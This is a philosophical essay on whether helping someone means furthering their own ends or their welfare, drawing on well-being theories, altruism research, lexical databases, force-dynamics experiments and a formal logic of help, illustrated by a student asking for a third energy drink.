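# Does Helping Someone Mean Serving Their Own Ends?

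## The question and the ideas it rests on

To help someone is, roughly, to act so that something goes better for them than it otherwise would have. The word covers holding a door, lending money, explaining algebra and pulling a swimmer out of a river. Sometimes the helper joins in what the other person is trying to do, and sometimes the helper just does them good. The two usually go together, so people seldom have to ask which one the word "help" requires. The question has become more practical because companies that build AI assistants now write definitions of helpfulness for them, and some of these definitions include care for the user's wellbeing. Whether such a definition describes the ordinary idea of help or adds a further ideal depends on what helping is.

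### A third energy drink

Mara has an exam at nine in the morning. At two that morning, still revising, she asks a friend to pass her a third energy drink. Her request is for the drink. Her immediate aim is to stay awake, and her ultimate goal, the reason she makes the request, is to pass the exam. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her. At that hour it depends mostly on her health and sleep, though the exam result also affects it.

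The friend (the helper, with Mara as the recipient) could serve any one of these while failing another. Passing her a caffeine-free can would meet her literal request but do nothing to keep her awake. Hiding the cans and quizzing her loudly until dawn would keep her awake without the drink, but might leave her too tired to read the exam questions. If she already knows the material and would do best on six hours' sleep, a friend who sends her to bed and promises to wake her at eight refuses the request and frustrates the immediate aim, but serves the goal behind both. This is called correcting a request, which means giving something other than what the recipient asked for because it better serves the recipient's own ultimate goal.

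Suppose instead that Mara is far behind, a night's work is her only chance of passing, and she has a heart condition that makes a third can dangerous. Handing it over serves her ultimate goal but endangers her health, while pouring it away protects her health but means she will fail the exam. A friend who pours it away while Mara protests is overriding a want, which means acting against what she wants for the sake of her welfare, when no goal she has stated calls for it.

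Which of these friends has helped her? Call an end anything a person wants to bring about or is trying to bring about, whether or not it is good for them. There are three candidate answers:

1. The end-based view: to help a person is always to further some end that person has.
2. The welfare-based view: to help a person is always to make that person better off.
3. The two-sense view: "help" has two related uses, one that concerns the recipient's ends and one that concerns the recipient's welfare.

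A clear case of helping that furthers none of the recipient's ends would refute the end-based view, but such cases are harder to construct than they seem. Although the friend who empties the can into the sink acts against Mara's wish, Mara presumably also wants to stay alive, so a defender can say that the friend serves that end. A real counterexample needs a recipient who lacks such background ends too, such as someone who no longer cares about their health or is too young to have any wants about it. The defender, in turn, must appeal to ends the recipient actually has, and can't reply that Mara would want the can gone if she thought it through. With enough reflection, a person would want almost anything that is good for them, so counting those wants would make the end-based view hardly different from its rival.

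The welfare-based view fails if there is a clear case of helping that leaves the recipient no better off than they would otherwise have been. Mara with the heart condition seems to be such a case. The friend who hands her the can has surely helped her stay awake, and she may be much worse off for it. A defender can answer that helping Mara stay awake does not amount to helping Mara, or that she is better off in one respect, because she passed, though worse off on balance. But most things people want have some good in them, so if being better off in any one respect is enough, the view rules out very little.

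The two-sense view accepts whatever either rival accepts, so neither kind of example counts against it. It would fail if some act of helping neither furthered an end nor did the recipient any good, or if a single broad meaning covered both uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "aunt", which applies to a mother's sister and a father's sister but has only one meaning, which doesn't specify the parent. Defenders of the two-sense view have to show that "help", unlike "aunt", has more than one meaning. The word "in" is a more promising model for them. A person can be in therapy or in the Mafia, but "in therapy and the Mafia" sounds like a joke. Many linguists treat "in" as polysemous. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu 2025) describes polysemy as a word's having more than one sense; the senses are usually related. Even "in", though, might have just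 one very general meaning, something like containment of a suitable kind.

### What makes a life go well

The welfare-based view depends on what welfare is, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the three families into which they usually sort the answers. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists name goods, such as knowledge and friendship, whose value to a person does not consist merely in pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. Robert Nozick's example of a machine that would give its user any experiences they liked for the rest of their life counts against hedonism, because many people think it would be a mistake to plug in. John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician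 who wants above all to count blades of grass is a problem for desire theories, because it is hard to believe that this is the best life for her. Objective list theorists are accused of élitism because they call things good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Knowing which theory is right would not settle what Mara's friend may do, since a person could hold a highly élitist theory of welfare and still think it wrong ever to interfere with someone for their own good.

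The desire theory matters most here because it brings the end-based and welfare-based views close enough that they can seem to agree. If Mara's life goes better whenever she gets what she wants, then furthering one of her ends makes her better off. The two views still differ, for reasons that come largely from the objections Heathwood (2016) collects and tries to answer in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*.

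The most obvious reason is that people have many desires at once. Heathwood imagines someone who craves a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. Anyone who hands them the slice furthers one of their ends. Heathwood replies on behalf of the theory that eating the pie is good in itself for the eater but bad all things considered, because it frustrates a string of later desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. So even on the simplest desire theory, a helper can further one end and leave the recipient worse off overall, as may happen with Mara's third can.

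Many desire theorists deal with the pie differently, by counting only what a person would want if they knew all the facts. This moves welfare further from the ends people actually have. In James Griffin's example, giving caviar to someone who has not acquired the taste does not benefit them, even if a better-informed version of them would want it. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being argues that a genuine desire theory must use actual desires. Anyone who still calls the caviar a benefit in effect holds an objective list theory.

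Other desires concern things outside one's own life. In Derek Parfit's example, a person meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, strongly wants the stranger to be cured, and never hears of them again. The stranger later recovers, but few people believe that this made the well-wisher's life go better. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes that something is good for a person only to the extent that they want it for their own sake. On this analysis, a desire involves a person who wants something, the thing they want, how strongly they want it, and a target, meaning someone for whose sake they want it. For example, a father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own.

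If the well-wisher now tries to arrange the stranger's treatment and a doctor assists, the doctor has, by any everyday standard, helped the well-wisher do it. On Barrett's version of the desire theory, the well-wisher need not be any better off, since the wish was for the stranger's sake. This is a very clear case against the welfare-based view, though a defender can again distinguish helping someone do a thing from helping them. A few philosophers also hold that the well-wisher does benefit, and on their view the case is no objection.

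In another of Parfit's cases, a drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for itself every morning. Someone who supplies the drug each day furthers one of the addict's ends. A desire theorist can still deny that the addict benefits, by counting only desires for things that truly appeal to the person and not mere dispositions to pursue something. Heathwood thinks this is a promising way to repair the theory. It also means that more of a person's ends can be furthered without benefiting them.

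Conversely, an act can satisfy a person's desire without furthering any of their ends. Some fans want their team to win as much as they want anything for themselves, and Heathwood finds it implausible that the win does them no good. But a fan in the stands is not trying to win the match, so a striker who scores satisfies the fan's desire but furthers none of the fan's ends. It would be strange to say that the striker had helped the fan.

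### Altruism and prosocial behaviour

Whether an act helps someone depends on what it does for them, whereas altruism in the usual sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* explains, means acting from a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. Mara's friend may hand over the can only to get back to sleep, but Mara still gets the can. Brennan (2025), in *Beneficence Beyond Charity*, illustrates the difference with two characters. Captain Hammer, a superhero who cares only about himself, helps people by saving them because it brings him fame, fortune and sex. Betty Benevolence wishes everyone well but has absurd beliefs about how things work, so she fails to help a man on fire when she pours gasoline on him. These examples don't show whether helping means serving someone's ends or their welfare, because the burning man both wants to live and would be better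 off alive.

Clavien and Chapuisat (2012), in *Altruism*, describe a father who ruins himself to pay for his son's law studies, sincerely hoping to give him a happy life, while the son secretly dreams of becoming a ballet dancer. The father's motive is altruistic in the common-sense use of the word, but whether he has helped is a separate question. On the end-based view, he has helped only if the degree serves some purpose of the son's own; on the welfare-based view, it depends on how the son's life turns out. Clavien and Chapuisat add that biologists use "altruism" differently, for behaviour that raises the reproductive success of others and permanently lowers the actor's own. Worker ants are altruistic in this sense, though they have no notion of another's welfare. Piaia Mendonca (2023), in *Altruistic Motivation Beyond Altruistic Desires*, argues that the standard definition by motive,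 an ultimate desire to increase the welfare of others, does not match the way people ordinarily use the word.

Psychologists often study helping under a wider heading, prosocial behaviour. An employee who compliments a boss in the hope of promotion intends the boss to feel good, so many psychologists would count the compliment as prosocial. It is not altruistic, because its aim is promotion, and most people would not say that the employee had helped the boss. The example comes from *Prosocial behavior and altruism* (Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann, 2021), which reviews how researchers define both terms. Almost all the definitions stress advancing other people's welfare, but they differ over whether the intention, the result or society's approval makes an act prosocial. Praying in private for a sick friend is prosocial by intention but probably not by result. Most researchers do not say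 which they mean. Of 273 articles on these subjects in four leading psychology journals between 2010 and 2021, only 70 gave a relevant definition. *Let's call it altruism!* instead treats helping as the wider class, which can include involuntary conduct that benefits others, and prosocial behaviour as its voluntary part.

These definitions can mislead anyone who wants to know whether helping someone requires promoting their welfare. If a psychologist defines helping as a kind of prosocial behaviour, and prosocial behaviour as the promotion of welfare, the welfare-based view is true by stipulation. Experiments that use this definition may reveal a good deal about when people do each other good, but they cannot count as support for the view.

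### Evidence about an ordinary concept

The dispute is over a concept that ordinary speakers already have, so the evidence has to come from them. Similarly, Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina report in *Not More than a Feeling* that rival camps of happiness theorists agree that a philosophical theory of happiness should fit the everyday concept.

One source of evidence is how people use the verb "help", including which constructions it appears in, what follows from sentences that contain it, and which combinations sound odd. In *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, Zwicky and Sadock describe tests for distinguishing a word with several meanings from a word with one unspecific meaning. They acknowledge that the tests wrongly predict an ambiguity in some cases where, by common sense, a sentence only has a special use. Critics have also objected that such tests fail for polysemy, which is what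 the two-sense view attributes to "help". *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* rejects that objection but concedes that the tests may be much harder to carry out than linguists had thought.

A speaker's protest that they meant something else doesn't settle what their words mean. A diner who orders filet mignon and gets it raw will say "that's not what I meant", while a customer who gets it raw at the butcher's will not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity explains that this need not give the phrase two meanings. Similarly, if Mara tells the friend who sends her to bed that this isn't the help she meant, her complaint shows what she expected but leaves the meaning of "help" open.

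Researchers can also study ideas of welfare by asking people to judge a described case. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (2024), Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues wrote short lives of a painter called Richard, varying one at a time how happy he was, whether he had wanted to be a painter, and how much he achieved. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how well Richard's life had gone for him. All three factors affected the ratings, and happiness had an especially strong effect. The everyday notion of welfare seems to combine all three, so assuming that ordinary people are desire theorists can't reconcile the end-based and welfare-based views.

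In the same study, Bronsteen and colleagues avoided the words "welfare" and "well-being" because they doubted that respondents would understand the question, but they acknowledge that some may have read the substitute differently. "Did the friend help Mara?" carries a similar risk, since a respondent may take it to be about whether the friend was kind or did the right thing. Readers also fill in what a story leaves out. Someone who can't believe that one more can would hurt her is judging a different case from the one the researcher wrote. Still, judgements of this kind probably deserve more weight here than in the theory of welfare, because it is much harder to see how most people could be wrong about what they call helping than about what is good for Richard.

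Psychologists can also study what people do when someone asks them for help. Conduct requires no reflection on words, so they can study it even in very young children, who may fetch an object that an adult cannot reach (instrumental helping) or comfort someone who is sad (empathic helping). But conduct depends on other motives, such as affection, good manners, laziness and the fear of blame, as well as on a person's concept of help. Suppose that most people in the friend's place would refuse Mara the can. They could still disagree about what help is. Some may think that refusing is the way to help her, while others may think that helping her would mean handing it over, but that tonight her heart matters more than helping.

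## What the verb "help" implies about the person helped

We can say that the friend helped Mara stay awake, helped her with her revision, or simply helped her. The infinitive "stay awake" names something Mara does, "with" usually introduces a task, and the bare object leaves open what the help was for. If "help" has one sense tied to ends and another tied to welfare, we would expect speakers to use the infinitive and "with" for Mara's ends and the bare object for her welfare. English roughly follows this pattern, with some important exceptions.

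### Definitions in lexical databases

FrameNet is a database that groups English words by the kind of situation they describe. FrameNet's *Assistance* describes a situation in which a helper benefits someone by enabling them to reach a goal they have. This definition ties the person's welfare to their ends. Framester's *Benefited_party*, which reproduces part of the same material, lists the party who benefits as a core element of the situation. FrameNet's example sentences fit the definition less neatly. In "Will you help the Government find your brother?" the goal is plain, but it is hard to see how finding him benefits the Government. Another example credits someone with helping a man "tremendously" by being his friend and showing him how to stand up for himself. This surely benefited him, but he may never have had the goal of becoming more assertive.

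VerbNet, a University of Colorado database, groups verbs by the constructions they share. VerbNet's *help-72.1* puts "help", "aid" and "assist" in one family with "succor", which means relieving someone's distress, and "abet", which means assisting in wrongdoing. Abetting a burglar need not do the burglar any good. The family has three roles: an agent, a beneficiary and a theme, which is the task or activity. VerbNet's *Thematic Role : Beneficiary* defines the beneficiary as a participant whom an event potentially advantages or disadvantages, and verbs such as "rob", "cost" and "forbid" have this role too, so the label by itself doesn't support the welfare-based view.

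VerbNet includes a theme even in "I helped him", where no word expresses one, though an older version, VerbNet's *help-72* (2013), puts a question mark beside it. Including the theme treats "I helped him" as short for "I helped him with something", so "help" needs no separate sense when it has only an object. This works for "I helped Tom", where it is natural to ask "With what?", but not for "The rain helped the crops", where that question is baffling and the natural one is "How?" The 2013 version also restricts the beneficiary to animate beings and organisations, which leaves out crops. A 2010 comment on the same page proposes adding a pattern for "Congress aided the recovery by lowering taxes", where the recovery is neither animate nor an organisation.

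Transitivity Net, a catalogue of English constructions at the University of Birmingham, comes closest to the two-sense view. In its *'V n with n'* construction, a person helps someone perform a task, as when a service assists customers with their translation needs. In its *'V n (Material)'* construction, an entity brings about positive change in a person, as when a relationship between parent and child helps a girl throughout her adult life, whether or not she has a particular project. But a catalogue of constructions would list these two separately even if the verb meant the same thing in both. "With" can also introduce a problem instead of a task, as when an ointment helps with itching by relieving it.

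### Help as a meeting of forces

The most detailed account of "help" followed by an infinitive comes from a theory called force dynamics. Talmy (2000), in *Force Dynamics in Language and Cognition*, argues that much of ordinary vocabulary describes two opposing forces. The thing at issue, which Talmy calls the Agonist, tends either to move or to stay at rest. The Antagonist opposes that tendency, and the stronger of the two determines the result. For example, a log on a slope stays still if a ridge is strong enough to stop it from rolling, while a ball keeps rolling through stiff grass if the grass is too weak to stop it.

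Talmy distinguishes "let" from "help" by the strength of the obstacle. A plug that comes loose and lets water flow out of a tank had been strong enough to hold the water back. For "help", Talmy assumes an obstacle that was too weak to stop anything. Mounds of earth hinder logs rolling down a slope, and smoothing the earth helps them roll. Benches hinder marchers crossing a plaza, and removing the benches helps them cross. The logs and the marchers would have got there anyway, but less easily. This fits a difference between "help" and "enable". "She helped him finish, though he would have finished anyway" makes sense, while the same sentence with "enabled him to finish" is close to a contradiction. But Talmy's pattern doesn't cover every use of "help". Someone who helps a neighbour lift a piano adds force rather than removing an obstacle, and the neighbour could not have lifted it alone.

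Talmy also points out that, apart from verbs of perception, only "make", "let", "have" and "help" take an object and then an infinitive without "to", as in "I made/let/had/helped the logs roll along the ground". All four describe one force acting on another, which suggests that their shared grammar reflects a shared kind of meaning. Logs have no intentions, so if the sentence with "helped" is good English, "help" plus an infinitive does not entail that the thing helped intends the result.

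The psychologist Phillip Wolff turned Talmy's idea into a testable model. In *For Want of a Nail*, Wolff, Barbey and Hausknecht (2010) describe a patient, the thing acted on, and an affector, whatever acts on it. The model distinguishes the main causal concepts by whether the patient tends towards the result, whether the affector's force agrees with that tendency, and whether the result comes about. Wolff and colleagues call the concept ALLOW when all three are true. Klettke and Wolff (2003), in *Differences in How English and German Speakers Talk and Reason about CAUSE*, call it ENABLE, and researchers in this tradition usually place "help" and "assist" with it.

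| Concept | Patient tends towards the result | Other force agrees with that tendency | Result occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAUSE | No | No | Yes | High winds caused the tree to fall |
| ENABLE/HELP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vitamin B enables the body to digest food |
| PREVENT | Yes | No | No | The ridge prevented the log from rolling |

Wolff and colleagues represent the forces as arrows and add them up. Suppose a boat's motor pushes it east, towards a buoy, with a force of 2, and the wind adds 1 in the same direction. The combined force is 3 towards the buoy, and the wind helps the boat reach it because both forces push the same way. If the motor pushes west with a force of 1 and the wind pushes east with 3, the wind causes the boat to reach the buoy. If the motor pushes east with 2 and the wind pushes west with 3, the wind prevents the boat from reaching it. Unlike Talmy's original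 pattern, this version covers the neighbour with the piano, since a helping force can push as well as get out of the way.

Wolff (2007), in *Representing Causation*, tested the model in six experiments. Participants categorised realistic 3D animations in which a physics simulator moved the objects according to the forces Wolff had entered. Their causal judgements depended on several forces, which they combined by a rough qualitative rule. The last two experiments extended the model to social causation, where one person influences another. Wolff and Song (2003), in *Models of causation and the semantics of causal verbs*, asked people in five experiments to sort and rate causal verbs. A rival family of theories predicts that enabling and preventing should each seem closer to causing than to each other. Force dynamics predicts that all three should seem about equally similar, and it fit people's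 responses better.

English and German speakers differed most in their choice of verb when the patient had no obvious tendency. Klettke and Wolff made animations in which one man used a rope to pull another man (the patient) across a line on a sled. The patient pushed backwards, pushed himself forwards or just sat there. Sixteen English speakers and sixteen German speakers watched this series and four similar ones. After each animation, they chose between a sentence with a causing verb ("cause" or "get", or the German equivalents) and one with an enabling verb ("let" or "enable"). When the patient resisted, English speakers chose the causing verb 83% of the time and German speakers 81%. When the patient pushed along, English speakers chose the enabling verb 89% of the time and German speakers 81%. When the patient was passive, English speakers chose the causing verb 58% of the time and German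 speakers only 33%.

So people readily use enabling verbs when the patient is already heading for the result, but disagree about using them when the patient does nothing. Klettke and Wolff did not include "help", which may well be more permissive. If the passenger had been struggling to cross the line and run out of strength, anyone would say the man with the rope helped him across. The animations show effort, but a person can have an aim without making any effort towards it.

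Wolff and colleagues allow for this by counting intentions as forces, alongside physical forces and social ones such as peer pressure. But then one person can have several tendencies at once. Talmy describes sentences such as "I held myself back from responding" as dividing a single mind into two opposed parts. Mara is similarly divided at two in the morning, when she means to stay awake but her body is falling asleep. We can say that the energy drink helps her stay awake, and also that the warm room helps her fall asleep, even though she is trying not to. "Help" plus an infinitive seems to require some tendency in the recipient, but that tendency need not be an aim.

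### Testing some hard sentences

Linguists often test what a sentence entails by adding a denial and checking for a contradiction. "She helped him find his keys, but he never found them" is a contradiction, so "She helped him find his keys" entails that he found them. The same test can show whether the person helped must have an aim. Most English speakers would probably share the judgements that follow, though a survey could overturn some of them.

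People who hear "she helped him fail" look for a reason why he would want to. Perhaps he was a conscript hoping to fail an army medical. If the speaker adds "although he was doing his best to pass", the sentence becomes sarcastic, but it still makes sense as a description of a tutor whose lessons made things worse. Most of the sarcasm disappears when the subject is a thing, so "Three nights without sleep helped him fail" is an ordinary, slightly wry remark. Hearers therefore assume that the person helped has the aim, but a speaker can cancel that assumption. The failure also doesn't have to benefit him, since she still helped the conscript fail even if he may turn out to be miserable as a civilian.

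"He helped her die" accurately describes a doctor who supplies lethal drugs at a patient's request, but it would be a euphemism for what a poisoner does. The same words can describe a nurse who keeps a dying patient company and eases her breathing, even if the patient doesn't want to die, because she is already dying. The force-dynamic table predicts this difference. The poisoner's healthy victim has no tendency towards death, so the right verb is "killed". The choice of verb doesn't depend on whether death was good for the person. Someone who thinks the doctor's patient lost several happy years can still agree that the doctor helped her die.

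The sentence "I helped him by refusing" has no infinitive to specify what the help was for. Suppose he had asked for a loan to gamble with. If he also wanted to give up gambling, the refusal corrected his request. If he didn't, it overrode what he wanted, yet "I helped him by refusing, although he had no wish to stop" is not obviously a contradiction. He may reply that it didn't help him, but that is a dispute about his life, not about the speaker's English. A defender of the end-based view can again point to some background end, such as the gambler's wish to keep his house, and the grammar doesn't rule that out. Adding an infinitive greatly limits what can count as help. "I helped him place the bet by refusing him the money" makes sense only with a very odd story behind it.

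The crops are a harder case for anyone who thinks that "help" always implies an aim. Rain helps the weeds too, and nobody is trying to grow those, so it isn't enough to reply that the speaker has the farmer's aims in mind. Weeds can do well or badly but rust cannot, and this affects which constructions sound natural. "The damp helped the rust spread" is fine, while "the damp helped the rust" is odd. When an infinitive follows the object, a process already under way seems to be enough. Without the infinitive, the object has to be something that can be in a better or worse condition.

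"The policy helped the environment" passes that test, since people regularly describe an environment as being in good or bad condition. In a 2003 experiment on intentional action by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will help them increase profits and will also help the environment. Speakers readily accept that an environment can be helped, although nobody supposes that it has goals.

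### From helping someone do something to helping them

Another test is to drop the infinitive and see whether the shorter sentence follows. If removing the benches helped the marchers cross the plaza, it helped the marchers. Smoothing the earth helped the logs roll, but nobody would conclude that it helped the logs. The inference also fails for the man whose sleepless nights helped him fail, and for Mara in the warm room. Either an aim, like the marchers', or a benefit seems to be enough for the inference to hold. If fresh air from a window helped an unconscious man come round, it helped him, though he was not trying to do anything.

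This is probably the best grammatical evidence for the two-sense view, because neither aims alone nor benefits alone can easily explain all these cases. It also weakens the welfare-based view's defence that helping someone do a thing does not amount to helping them. "She helped him rob the bank, but she did not help him" sounds paradoxical until the speaker adds "really" or explains that prison ruined his life.

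Denying the benefit shows a similar difference. "I helped Tom revise all week, but it did him no good" is a sensible complaint, while "The tablets helped Tom, but they did him no good" is a contradiction. The linguistics talk *Events with benefits* (2026) argues that any actual benefit to a beneficiary comes after the event and is never part of what completes it. If Martha carves a toy for a baby, the carving is complete when the toy is, even if the baby never touches it. Helping Tom revise is similar, but the tablets case is different because the speaker is reporting a benefit to Tom.

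Good intentions alone don't make either kind of sentence true, as Betty Benevolence's gasoline showed. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, argue that knowing whether a young child helped with the grocery shopping requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the child. That comparison works equally well for a task and for someone's health, so it does not favour either sense.

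### Verbs for helping in other languages

If "help" has two meanings, we might expect some other language to use a different verb for each. *HELP*, an entry in a University of Pavia database of verbs, covers ten languages, with "I helped the boys" as its typical context. It lists one verb for nine of them, including Russian, Italian and Mandarin, and two for the Japanese of Hokkaido, *tasuke-ru* and *tetuda(w)-u*. Roughly, Japanese speakers use *tasukeru* for rescuing people or getting them out of trouble and *tetsudau* for assisting with work. This is close to the distinction between doing people good and joining in what they are doing, but not quite the same, since people in trouble generally want someone to rescue them. The nine single entries are weak evidence that "help" has only one meaning, because a list built around one context can easily miss a second verb.

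The same entry shows that German, Russian, Icelandic, Eastern Armenian and Latin put the person helped in the dative, the case these languages typically use for someone who is given something. German *schaden* and Latin *nocere*, which both mean "to harm", also take the dative, so the case alone doesn't show that speakers think of helping as giving someone a benefit.

### One broad meaning or two

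Crops and environments can be helped though they have no aims, so the meaning of "help" does not always include an aim in the thing helped. This does not refute the end-based view, which is only about helping people, but its defenders need to explain why the same verb should require an aim in people but not in weeds. They could say that once a creature has ends, helping it means furthering them. That claim has to be tested on people who have no relevant aim at the time, which takes more than grammar.

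It is less clear that the two uses amount to two meanings. If rain watered the fields and washed away footprints, someone could say "The storm helped the crops and the fugitives". The pairing is unexpected, but it is much less of a joke than "in therapy and the Mafia". People can also say that pouring away the can helped Mara in one way but not in another. That would be strange if the two ways were separate meanings, just as it would be strange to say that the edge of a river is a bank in one way but not in another.

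Both results suggest that "help" has one broad meaning, something like making things go better or more easily. They don't settle the matter, because closely related senses might behave in the same way. If there is only one broad meaning, the two-sense view is wrong about the word. But that would do little to support the rival views, since someone can help a burglar without doing him any good, and fresh air can help revive an unconscious man who isn't trying to do anything.

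## Helping as contributing to what another person is trying to do

Weeds and unconscious men are difficult cases for any definition of helping that mentions goals. The few philosophers who have defined helping still mention goals, probably because most of them came to the topic from the study of joint action, such as moving a sofa or painting a house together, where everyone involved is trying to do something. In *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, Bottazzi and Troquard remark that ethicists ask whether helping is a duty, but philosophers have written little about what helping is. Their definition is an unusually exact version of the end-based view, and they arrived at it by critically examining an earlier definition.

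### Intention and acceptance

The earlier definition comes from Raimo Tuomela's *Cooperation* (2000). Tuomela treats helping as a lopsided kind of cooperation, as when a traveller with too many bags lets a companion with none carry a few. He holds that a helper helps a recipient achieve a goal if and only if the recipient acquired the goal autonomously, the helper intends to contribute to the recipient's achieving it and carries out that intention, and the recipient accepts this. The word "autonomously" is meant to exclude coercion. If a gang forces a shopkeeper to store stolen goods and then carries the boxes in for him, he may accept the gang's "help", but only because of the threat. The definition doesn't require the goal to be good for the recipient.

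Tuomela thought this definition too strong, and Bottazzi and Troquard agree. They object mainly to the acceptance condition. People can't accept help they don't know about, yet a former manager who puts in a good word for a job applicant helps him get the job even if he never hears of it. Refusal doesn't seem to prevent help either. Suppose a walker with a bad knee insists on carrying his full pack to the next hut, and overnight a friend moves his tent into her pack. He may be furious when he finds out, but she has still helped him get there. Acceptance probably looks essential because so much help is impossible without it, such as carrying a bag for someone who won't let go of it.

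Bottazzi and Troquard also leave the helper's intention out of their definition of helping. A toddler who hands back a dropped object may be acting on impulse, and they don't want the definition to depend on whether an impulse is an intention. They think people can help by accident, too.

### A formula for successful help

What remains is an attempt by the recipient and something the helper does about it. Bottazzi and Troquard write this in a logic of "bringing it about", which describes actions only by their results. It has two operators:

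- E_a γ means that person a brings it about that γ, where γ is any statement, such as "the door is open".
- A_b γ means that person b tries to bring it about that γ.

With → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", their definition of "a successfully helps b to bring about γ" is:

[a:b]γ = E_a(A_b γ → γ) ∧ A_b γ

In words, the helper brings it about that if the recipient tries to achieve γ, then γ is the case, and the recipient does try. Few rules govern the operators for bringing about and trying. If someone brings about γ, then γ is the case (E_a γ implies γ), but someone can try to achieve γ and fail. Nobody brings about a logical truth. Bringing something about also doesn't imply trying to, since people may do it by mistake.

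These rules are enough to show that successful help implies γ:

1. Suppose that [a:b]γ holds. By definition, both E_a(A_b γ → γ) and A_b γ hold.
2. Whatever a brings about is the case, so A_b γ → γ.
3. Since b is trying (A_b γ), it follows that γ.

This agrees with ordinary English, in which nobody can help a man find keys that he never finds. The formula also does not imply that either person brings about the result alone, which seems right, since when two neighbours carry a piano upstairs, neither carries it up alone. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (Troquard, 2025) extends the formula to three people lifting a piano. They lift it together if each of them tries and each brings it about that, if the other two try, the piano goes up.

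Bottazzi and Troquard's main illustration comes from the logician Dag Elgesem, whose one-year-old son was learning to eat with a spoon. Whenever the boy missed his mouth, his father put the food in for him. Let γ be "the boy has food in his mouth". The father brings it about that if the boy tries to get food into his mouth, it gets there, which is written E_father(A_boy γ → γ). The boy does try, which is written A_boy γ, so γ follows even when he misses. If the boy had eaten enough and clamped his mouth shut, A_boy γ would be false, and his father would not be helping him eat by forcing the spoon in.

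A small change to the formula makes it describe hindrance instead of help. Bottazzi and Troquard describe a driver in heavy traffic who speeds up slightly whenever the driver alongside tries to change lanes. She brings it about that if he tries to get into the lane, he does *not* get in, whereas a helper would bring it about that he does. If he had not noticed an oncoming lorry, blocking him would save his life, but it would still count as hindrance under the formula, which doesn't take welfare into account. That is the correct verdict on whether she helped him change lanes. But the formula can't express the question of whether she helped *him*, because it always needs some γ that the recipient is trying to achieve.

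### Accidents

In a football match, an attacker shoots and the ball bounces off a defender into the net. Tuomela's definition does not count this as help, since the defender did not intend to contribute and the attacker did not accept any help. Bottazzi and Troquard do count it as help, because the attacker was trying to score and the defender, by standing where he did, brought about his success.

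Most speakers would probably agree, perhaps reluctantly, that the defender helped the attacker score. *On The Logic of Intentional Help*, an older note by Chisholm and Zimmerman (1996), gives another example. A scientist who bitterly opposes building a bomb publishes research that helps a manufacturer build one. The manufacturer did not help the scientist build a bomb, because the scientist wasn't building one. Chisholm and Zimmerman conclude that the person who receives help in doing something must know what they are doing, while the helper need not. The first claim looks too strong for cases like the warm room that helps Mara fall asleep, but it concerns bringing an event about, and Mara isn't bringing her sleep about. The second claim seems right, and it counts against Tuomela.

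Tuomela's word "contribute" does, however, fit a small contribution among many better than the formula does. A friend who tests Mara on ten flashcards contributes to her passing the exam, but he may not bring it about that if she tries to pass, she passes. He would do that only if the flashcards supplied the last thing she needed, and perhaps not even then, because she might have passed without them.

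Bottazzi and Troquard do have a weaker version for efforts that may fail, in which the helper only tries to make the recipient's attempt succeed. This version distinguishes two ways Lucy fails to help Charlie Brown in the *Peanuts* comic strips, which Troquard discusses. She is supposed to hold a football steady while he runs up and kicks it. Usually she pulls it away at the last moment, so she neither helps nor tries to. In a strip from November 1952, she holds the ball so tightly that he can't kick it. There she may well be trying to help, though she fails.

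### Readiness that nobody needed

Elgesem's son sometimes got the food in by himself. Bottazzi and Troquard hold that Elgesem helped him even then, because what matters in helping is being prepared to step in. They say the same of someone who sees their partner about to open the front door and reaches for the keys, but the partner finds her own first.

This is their least convincing verdict. The unused keys made no difference, so it is more natural to say that the partner who had them was ready to help. "I helped her open the door" would be an odd thing for that partner to say. The claim that the father helps is more plausible, but perhaps for another reason. Because he is there, his son can practise with the spoon without going hungry, so the father helps him learn to eat even during the mouthfuls the boy manages alone.

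Bottazzi and Troquard call help "decisive" when the recipient does not bring about the result himself. Requiring all help to be decisive would exclude too much, including the help given to Talmy's marchers, who would have crossed the plaza anyway but found it easier with the benches gone. A better requirement would be that the helper makes the result more likely or easier to reach, but their logic can't express this because it leaves out time and change. Their stronger condition fails because of the same omission. They call assistance "strongly decisive" when the recipient's trying implies that γ is false, but successful help implies that γ is true, so no successful help could meet the condition.

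### Mistakes about what someone is trying to do

A Norwegian television advertisement for a chocolate bar shows a case of mistaken help. A jogger returns to his sports car, parked near a cliff, and stretches with his hands against it. A passing truck driver thinks the jogger is struggling to push the car over the edge, so he stops and pushes it over for him.

Bottazzi and Troquard think this has "an aspect of helping behavior", and they add a third operator, Bel_a, for what the helper believes. In "subjective help", the helper's belief that the recipient is trying replaces the trying itself:

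E_a(Bel_a A_b γ → γ) ∧ Bel_a A_b γ

γ follows by the same steps as before, and the car goes over the cliff, but it doesn't follow that anyone wanted it to. They illustrate the difference with a light that comes on only if someone presses button 1 and someone also presses button 2 or button 3. The helper controls buttons 1 and 2, and the recipient controls button 3. A helper who presses only button 1 leaves it to the recipient to turn on the light. A helper who believes the recipient wants light and presses both buttons turns it on even if the recipient is asleep.

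"Subjective help" is a reasonable name for what the truck driver thought he was doing, but it isn't a kind of help, just as a subjective cure isn't a kind of cure. The driver himself would agree that he hadn't helped once he saw the jogger's reaction. Psychologists may still need the notion, since an experimenter who only pretends to struggle with a cabinet door can learn a lot from a child who opens it.

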